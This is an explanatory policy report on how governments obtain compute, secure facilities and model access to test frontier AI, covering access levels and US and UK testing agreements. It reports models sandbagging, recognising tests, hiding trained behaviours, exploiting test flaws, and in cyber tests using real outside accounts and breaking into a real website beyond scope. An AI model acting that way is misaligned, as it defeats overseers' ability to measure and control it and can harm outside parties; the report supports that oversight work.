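# Government computing power, national laboratories and model access for examining frontier AI

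## What a government needs in order to examine a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate a contract, whereas older AI programs each did one job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the handful of companies, most of them American, that build frontier models. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test the models for themselves. Their main worry is that abilities useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon.

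### Weights, training and evaluations

A very long list of numbers, called weights, determines what a model produces in response to a given input. To train a model, a developer starts with weights that are close to random, feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and has a program adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. For a frontier model, this occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing such requests.

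Running a model is much cheaper than training it because it uses far less compute, the processing capacity that engineers measure in operations, chip-hours or money. The computer loads the finished weights, takes in a request and calculates a response without changing the weights. A tester mostly has to run a model, so a public body can hope to examine one whose training cost far more than the body's whole annual budget.

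An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure hacking skill, for example, testers may build an imitation of a company's network, instruct the model to reach a protected file, and let it work for several hours with the tools a real attacker would use. They record how far it gets, repeat the attempt many times because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and compare the results with those of an earlier model or a human specialist. Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluations until February 22, 2027.

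Developers also run evaluations, and usually publish the results at release in a document called a system card or model card. A government can learn a good deal from these cards, but it cannot verify the results. The developer chose the tests, the version of the model, the number of attempts and which results to publish. If a card reports that a model failed nine out of ten steps in planning a biological experiment, an outside reader cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the testers gave it two minutes and no tools. Such a figure can mislead even when the developer is honest. A company that wants to release a product next week has an obvious reason to stop testing once the results seem reassuring.

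ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with the car industry. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards, while Washington has largely trusted AI companies to police themselves. One practical reason the crash test is hard to copy is that a safety agency can buy a car from a dealer, but it cannot buy a model that the developer has not yet released, or a copy without the refusals and filters that customers get.

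Government testing also requires the public to trust the testing agency instead of the developer. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to a US arrangement in which one agency both sets the standard for a model and judges whether the model meets it, because nobody outside the agency can then catch its errors. The agency's word is somewhat better than the developer's, because the agency does not earn money from the release, but it is weaker than evidence that a third party can check.

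### The four needs

An examination needs access to the model, compute to run the tests, a secure place to run them in, and staff who know how.

A government first needs access to the model, because its other resources are no use without it. Access ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its weights. Its timing matters as much as its depth, because findings that arrive after release come too late to change it. For most of the leading American models, the developer decides who gets access. Open-weight models don't require the developer's permission, because anyone can download their weights. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in this form in June 2026, US government testers could assess it without asking the company for anything.

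A government needs enough computing power to run a very large model many times in the weeks before a release. It also needs security that protects both the model and the test. The weights are the developer's most valuable asset, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The test itself may contain classified knowledge about weapons or about weaknesses in real computer systems. The staff must include engineers who can get a model to perform at its best and specialists in the subject under test who can tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous.

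The UK's AI Security Institute lists its resources as access to leading models before their release, priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, over 100 technical staff, and £66 million in funding per financial year. Money pays for the computing and staff, but it does not by itself buy access to the models.

These needs depend on each other. In a hypothetical case, a developer tells a health ministry that it will release a new model in four weeks. The ministry fears the model could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, so its scientists write 500 test tasks, each to be tried ten times.

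- Suppose the developer refuses access. The ministry waits for the release and then tests the public version, which declines to answer. It has now measured the refusals, and still does not know what the model would reveal to someone who got around them.
- Suppose the developer agrees and hands over a copy, but the ministry has little compute. If each attempt takes an hour, the 5,000 attempts would keep one running copy of the model busy for almost seven months. To finish in four weeks, the ministry needs eight copies running day and night.
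- Suppose it has the machines, but they sit on an ordinary office network. The developer will not put its weights there, and the ministry's own security officers will not let the virus questions near it.
- Suppose, finally, that all of this is in place and the ministry lacks skilled staff. The tests run, and the model fails most of them. Nobody can say whether it lacks the knowledge or whether the testers set it up badly, and the minister receives a comforting number that may be wrong.

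The last failure is probably the most dangerous, because it looks like a completed examination.

### The main testing bodies

The US government's civilian testing centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was housed within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST said its purpose was to "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced systems. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its priorities changed too. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science policy, reported that the centre would now serve as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

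On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As part of this change, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name can mislead newcomers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre therefore examines the same kinds of system as before.

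NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and coordinates with the military, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. Another of its duties is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could conflict with its job of testing the industry's products.

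CAISI leads only the unclassified work, but its agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of that announcement in May 2026, some of them on models not yet released to the public.

The centre has done this with very little money and few staff. ABC News puts its yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the centre's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratios differ because Transformer also counts a government loan that adds about $5 million a year to the American total.

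UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It tests leading models before and after release, reports its findings to ministers and allied governments, and researches ways to make models safer. The EU AI Office is primarily a regulator, though it also tests models. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

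The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy have expertise and facilities that CAISSI lacks. The NSA, part of the Department of War, leads the US government's work in cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA 2026). It has some of the government's deepest technical knowledge of hacking, and its Super Intelligence Security Center works on the security of AI systems. The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, most of which are run by outside contractors. Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. The guide also describes the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and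 Sandia, which have classified facilities and scientists who understand chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

In the United States, no single agency meets all four needs. CAISI has the agreements and a small group of respected testers, while the national laboratories have the large computers and secure buildings. A thorough examination of a dangerous capability may require several agencies to cooperate, and a failure at any one of them can delay the others.

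### Who can compel a developer

Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand model access from an unwilling developer. UK AISI has no regulatory powers of its own and relies on agreements with companies and its standing inside government. UK AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer.

CAISSI is in an even weaker position. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. No statute sets out its responsibilities either, so an administration can rewrite them or give them to another agency without going to Congress. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, the bill would make CAISSI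 more stable and slightly better funded but leave its work largely unchanged. It would not require companies to submit models.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a pre-release review of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models fall under the review, but developers take part by choice. The Energy Department's laboratories have no authority over developers, but they can test models that others bring them.

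In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's reporting suggests that the centre had tested one of the models only days earlier, and that its findings had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on officials and business leaders close to the president. Export controls don't give the government the power to examine a model. But a company that has seen a competitor's product blocked has a strong reason to agree when government testers ask for access, so "voluntary" agreements in the United States are now made under that threat.

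A government starting from nothing works in a rough order. It first decides what access its tests require, then obtains it, by agreement if developers are willing and by law if they are not. Next it estimates the compute and staff it needs and prepares a secure place for the tests. The machines may come from national laboratories, research computing programmes, public supercomputers or the AI companies themselves. Using the companies' machines raises the question of whether a tester should depend on the firms it tests. Some governments also consider training their own large models, partly to build the skills that testing requires. The last step is to assess whether the examinations changed what developers released.

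## Deciding what kind of access the tests require

The access a government should ask for depends on what it wants to find out. Deeper access lets testers answer harder questions but usually poses more risk to the developer. A government that asks for full access may therefore spend months negotiating for access its tests never use.

Researchers sort access by how much of a model's workings it exposes. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and change the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access falls in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and time to test it as separate parts of access, because a tester can have plenty of one and little of another.

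### Sending inputs and reading outputs

Any customer can use the public interface, so testing through it needs no special agreement and exposes the developer to almost no extra risk. Testers can see what the released product does for an ordinary user, including which requests it refuses, but not how well the model could answer those requests. Companies also cap the number of requests from each account and may ban an account that sends hundreds of questions about pathogens.

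Raising usage limits makes test results more reliable. If a model gives a dangerously useful answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester limited to 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Limits matter even more for long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance in a simulated hacking exercise improved by up to 59% when UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at the highest budget. Raising the limits takes some of the developer's computing capacity and staff time, but it leaves the model's refusals in place.

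To get past the refusals, testers need a reduced-safeguard version of the model, which lacks some or all of the usual protections. Commercial models usually have two kinds: training that teaches the model to refuse, and separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. With a reduced-safeguard version, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who got around these protections. In May 2026, NIST said developers frequently supplied such versions to its testing centre, then called CAISI. Even with a good set-up, a poor score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may be deliberately underperforming.

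The developer takes a risk by handing out a model that will help with a cyberattack, because even an honest tester can have an accident. In July 2026, UK AISI ran models with their cyber classifiers off and internet access on, and told them to attack a simulated network. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI (2026) reported that two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used real outside accounts and services. At Irregular, a private testing company, a misconfigured environment let an OpenAI model break into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target.

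Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text. Testers who can read the reasoning have a better chance of learning why a model failed, such as whether it lacked the knowledge to answer or decided to refuse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. However, a model can act on something it never writes down, so an innocent-looking transcript is weak evidence of good behaviour.

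### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Testers use it to find out what the model could do for someone willing to retrain it, and whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. The results can be ambiguous, because a higher score may mean the training uncovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The developer risks a leak of the altered model or the data used to alter it, but can reduce the risk by keeping both on its own servers.

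Access to internal activity lets testers see the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. The simplest form shows the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. A tester can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular short answer is without asking the question thousands of times. A fuller form exposes the activations, the intermediate values inside the model. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to find patterns in the activations that tend to accompany behavior such as deception. Probes can pick up signs that never appear in the text, but they also raise false alarms, and nobody can yet read a model's aims from its activations with confidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design.

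With a copy of the full weights, testers can do all of this on their own machines, but they may not need one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could run the testers' code on its own servers and return the results, without letting anyone copy the weights. This would allow nearly every white-box technique, although designing an interface both flexible and secure enough was still an open research problem. The best reason to insist on a copy is probably secrecy, because a government that runs classified weapons questions on a company's servers may reveal them to the company. But handing over a copy exposes the developer to the risk of theft, and the government has to find suitable hardware and protect the weights. The weights alone also don't show how the finished product behaves, because its filters and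 tools are separate software.

### Documents and time

Testing a model can't answer questions about the company's conduct, such as whether the training data included dangerous biology or whether the safeguards were on when the developer ran its own tests. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. A developer can disclose a lot of this information or very little. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR had to trust that OpenAI's statement was accurate.

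More detailed documents help testers decide where to look. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the safeguards should block. These documents would be valuable to an attacker or a competitor. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

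How much testers can do with their other access depends on how much time they have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet UK AISI and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat a test that broke. A longer examination may delay the model's release. The model may also change during those weeks, so testers end up examining a version that nobody will use.

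### Whether black-box tests are enough

In January 2024, outside testers of the leading private models could usually do little more than query them. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers must guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Testers who find a harmful answer have shown that a problem exists, but they cannot rule one out, however many harmless answers they get. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

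Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect cases that look like pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

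Their objection that black-box testers could not study a model separately from its filters has since lost some force, because some developers now let government testers switch individual filters off. The concern about concealment remains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that a few weeks of black-box testing, with some internal information, can reveal dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out. It would miss abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out, as well as any deliberate concealment by the company. To catch most concealment, they would want white-box access and years of continuous monitoring, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026. They estimate, very roughly, that the basic audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and the most demanding ones cost several million dollars a year.

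The case for black-box testing is partly practical. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the evidence comes directly from the system's behaviour, the same test works on models built in different ways, and testers can repeat it often. They accept that such testing reveals little about a developer's intentions or working practices. A stronger version of the case is that well-designed black-box tests catch most of what matters, so deeper access is rarely worth the effort.

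In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this bolder view. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best black-box method, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the target, reached 58%. The white-box tools did worse than this, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%.

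These results show that white-box tools add little when the user is unskilled, but they are not very reassuring about black-box tests. The agent had ten guesses and knew that each model was hiding something, which a real tester would not know, and its best method still failed in four investigations out of ten. Most of the improvement also disappeared on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

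In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which a model sandbags, or conceals an ability during a test. One team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could, and gave the three normal models odd habits as decoys. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using the models' outputs, varied prompts and probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

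Two out of five is still a poor score, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability. Some normal models improved as well, so the team could not use the improvement to prove concealment. A government that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be does not need that proof, and on this evidence it should ask for fine-tuning access before it asks for activations. The evidence comes from only one investigating team, and deliberately trained sandbaggers may be easier to correct than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to.

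### Models that recognise a test

Black-box results are useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it would in ordinary use. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave well because it is being tested, or hide a dangerous ability. It may also behave badly because it treats the simulated consequences as unreal. Testers who see only the final answers are unlikely to notice any of this.

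*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It asked each model to identify the tests among 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, scored highest overall. If the trend has continued, today's models are even better at spotting tests.

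A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or change its behaviour if it does. So far the effects on behaviour seem small. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but saw only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Apollo Research told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the company to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, though its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo could detect this suspicion only because OpenAI had supplied the reasoning text.

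Even so, the doubt alone can stop an examination. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model reliably follows its intended goals (an alignment assessment) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company while testers watched for sabotage of safety research. The AI Security Institute has found that more realistic software mostly stops models from recognising the test environment, but when asked, they could still identify alignment tests by their tasks.

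Testers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved as it did with real users. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

### Supplying the tools around a model

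Much of what a current model can do depends on the software around it, called a harness. The harness gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, stores its notes, and lets it try again after a mistake. In a hacking test that lasts for hours, a model without a good harness may lose track of what it has already tried and fail a task it could have completed. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work into a summary the model could keep using.

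A developer should therefore supply its best harness, tool settings and advice along with the model. OpenAI now asks testers of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. That is a sensible minimum, but attackers can build something better, and UK AISI built a custom harness for its tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Sharing a harness is a risk for the developer, because the design may be a trade secret too.

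Testers also need the step-by-step record of each attempt. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A government that received only the scores could not have made that correction.

### Models that anyone can download

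A government can avoid most of these negotiations when a model's weights are open. It can download the model, fine-tune it, study its activations and question it about secret matters for as long as it likes, without telling the developer. But everyone else has the weights too, so findings can no longer prevent the release. Attackers can also retrain the model, which makes fine-tuning an essential part of testing it. The download may not include the filters, harness or training records that the developer uses.

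Missing training records are a particular problem when a government suspects foreign influence. Simple questions in several languages can reveal an obvious political slant, but a secret loyalty may appear only in certain situations. Training data could help testers trace a planted behaviour to its source, but a foreign developer has little reason to hand over the data.

Much of the evidence about access also comes from open-weight models, because researchers can examine them freely. The sandbagging experiment and the main AuditBench results both used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Methods that work or fail on that model may not do the same on a much more capable one.

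### The least access for five common questions

| What the government wants to know | Least access likely to answer it | What testers would miss with less |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological misuse:** could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | A reduced-safeguard version with raised usage limits | Knowledge hidden by refusals, and dangerous answers that appear only rarely |
| **Cyber capability:** how much of an attack could the model carry out? | A reduced-safeguard version with a strong harness, tools and a large token budget | Long tasks that the model can finish only with the right software and enough attempts |
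| **Hidden behaviour:** does the model conceal abilities or aims? | Reasoning text and fine-tuning, with internal activity as a further check; even this is not yet reliable | Sandbagging, and signs that the model recognised the test |
| **Strength of safeguards:** how hard are the protections to get around? | The version planned for release, a reduced-safeguard version for comparison, and control over individual filters | Whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and how harmful a blocked answer would have been |
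| **Foreign influence:** does the model serve another state's interests? | The public interface for an obvious slant; fine-tuning, internal activity and training records for a planted loyalty | Behaviour that appears only in particular situations, and where it came from |

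## Obtaining access by voluntary agreement

Few governments can order a developer to hand over a model, so most have to ask for access. They usually do this through a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what two parties intend to do, which normally creates no legal duties. The developer lets a civilian testing body examine its models, often before release. In return, the testing body protects the information it receives and shares its findings with the developer.

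Under such an agreement, the developer connects the testers to the new model. The developer's engineers answer questions during the test, and the testers report their findings before the launch. The developer then decides whether to change the model, add safeguards or release it as planned, and the testers cannot stop the release.

### What an agreement has to settle

An agreement has to define which models it covers. The American agreements of 2024 covered each company's "major new models", according to ANSI's *AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). But a company can change a released model substantially without renaming it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists changes that could justify retesting, such as connecting the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it.

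Timing determines how thorough the tests can be. UK AISI sorted its tests into three levels:

- Automated tests run in a few days, but need one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written them up.
- Tests with some manual work by specialists take one to two weeks.
- The deepest examinations, which can include uplift evaluations, can take several weeks.

To save time, the institute prepares and reviews its tests and a draft of the report before the model arrives. It also considered doing most of the work on a proxy, an earlier model similar to the one due for release, but nobody had worked out how similar the two models would need to be.

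The parties also need to agree on which versions of the model the government will get. UK AISI wanted both the version that customers would get and a "helpful-only" version, which has reduced safeguards and no refusal training. It also asked for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tuning access, and regular conversations with the engineers who knew the model best. Some developers already have something close to a helpful-only version. In 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

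Confidentiality terms have to protect both the developer and the testers. At UK AISI, only people on a named list can see a given company's material, and staff use one code name for the company and another for each pre-release test. The developer may be able to record the test questions as they reach its servers and train its next model on them, so UK AISI suggests a non-logging guarantee, a promise by the developer not to record what the testers send. In the United States, the terms must also cover other agencies, because NIST lets evaluators from across government take part in tests and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

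The agreement also needs to cover who owns the results. A test record contains the government's questions and the developer's unreleased outputs, so each side may object if the other passes it on. In 2024, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute, as Alder reported for FedScoop, a news site about government technology. A developer could dispute this sharing if the agreement had no clause on sharing with allies. The right to publish needs a separate clause, because a testing body can own a report and still be unable to release it.

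Finally, the parties should settle what happens if one of them leaves the agreement. The testers need to know how much notice they will get, whether they can finish a test under way, and whether they can keep their records.

Outsiders can rarely find out how real agreements deal with these points. The public knows the American agreements mainly from short official announcements, which leave out ownership, publication and exit. Britain has published several memoranda in full, but they contain almost nothing about how the tests work.

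### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for giving the institute access to new models and for joint research. The institute and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to the AI Security Institute's list of publications.

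The centre, by then renamed CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as the government technology site MeriTalk reported. NIST attributed the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers gained or lost access.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and classified testing. CAISI had already completed 40-odd evaluations before these agreements. Developers often supplied model versions with reduced safeguards, but the announcement contains no promise that they always will.

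Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans by the company and NIST to develop shared datasets, methods and workflows for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. This should improve the tests, but Microsoft will know any dataset it helped to build, so CAISI also needs tests that Microsoft has never seen.

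The Commerce Department removed the details from its website within a week of the announcement. Visitors first found an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The main terms are still available in outside records such as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The department did not explain the removal, but the work seems to have continued, as Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

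Publication was affected more. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A developer's consent would not have helped, because the centre's own government had blocked publication. A foreign partner can sometimes publish instead. In July, the AI Security Institute published a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. That was probably an easier case than an unreleased American model, since no developer's secrets were at stake.

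Other American arrangements also depend on consent, including the pre-release review under Order 14409. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release the document or the metrics. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices in September.

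### The British agreements

UK AISI had begun pre-release testing of models by February 2024, a year before its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed a memorandum with Anthropic. The British memoranda therefore added to existing working relationships. They deal mostly with economic growth and public services.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the subject in one paragraph, in which the two sides agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI through UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative, stating that the cooperation "may include" expanding the company's partnership with UK AISI and setting up a programme to share technical information. Neither document mentions access to unreleased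 models.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The parties did not define "priority technical access", so Google DeepMind could honour the agreement by providing a finished model three days before launch, or a helpful-only version a month before.

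UK AISI and Google DeepMind also signed a research memorandum that month. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the memorandum provides for joint publications and shared data, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds that the company will share access to its proprietary models. Joint publication works well for research on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning, but it would be a poor rule for test results because a co-author can delay a paper it dislikes.

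All three DSIT memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They also allow for separate binding agreements, so the rules on confidentiality, versions and publication may well be in contracts that the public has not seen.

UK AISI announced its partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the American partnership was announced. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research into how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and into how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft says the purpose of its two agreements includes testing its own frontier models, but neither party's announcement specifies when UK AISI will get a model or in what form.

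A government can also sign a memorandum without getting model access. The Australian Government (2026) signed one with Anthropic in April, under which the two sides plan technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The text does not mention testing Anthropic's models, before or after release.

### What the testers received

Few terms of these agreements are public, so the best evidence of an agreement's value is what testers had access to before a launch. Developers describe this access in their system cards, though seldom completely.

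UK AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in September 2025. That was too short even to run its automated tests, check the results and write them up, according to the institute's own estimates from a year earlier. Two months later, UK AISI ran its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on a pre-release snapshot, a copy saved before the model was final. A snapshot can be nearly identical to the released model, but readers have to trust the developer on that unless the testers check again after launch.

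OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 is more specific about versions. CAISI and UK AISI each received a "representative launch checkpoint", meaning a saved copy close to the one customers would get, and another copy that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's specialists used both, switching to the second copy when the first refused. This is close to what UK AISI had asked for in 2024. The card's passages on these cyber tests do not give how many days the testers had, so a reader cannot judge whether they ran out of time.

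The fourth case is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI did not receive it before launch, although comparable American organisations did, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper also reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so UK AISI could not test it as a customer after launch either. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, but it blocks much of the sensitive work that government testers want to examine.

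Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). It is unclear whether the request influenced Anthropic. At about the same time, OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra with UK AISI before releasing it.

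### How agreements fail

An agreement can fail while both sides still call it a success. Outsiders can usually see the signs by comparing each new release with the last one.

| Failure | Sign | Term that would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Late access** | The testers report only automated results, or describe their findings as preliminary | At least 20 business days, counted from the day the model works properly on the testers' system |
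| **An earlier version than the one released** | The system card mentions a snapshot or an early checkpoint and does not explain what changed later | A list of later changes, and a short retest of the final version before launch |
| **No right to publish** | The developer's system card is the only public account of the government's tests | Ten business days for the developer to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, with no veto over the findings |
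| **Scope too narrow** | An important upgrade comes out under an old name, and nobody outside the company has tested it | Tests for any model or update that performs clearly better on agreed measures, whatever its name |
| **Withdrawal without penalty** | A new model's system card no longer mentions testers who examined its predecessors | Written notice with reasons, which the government may publish |

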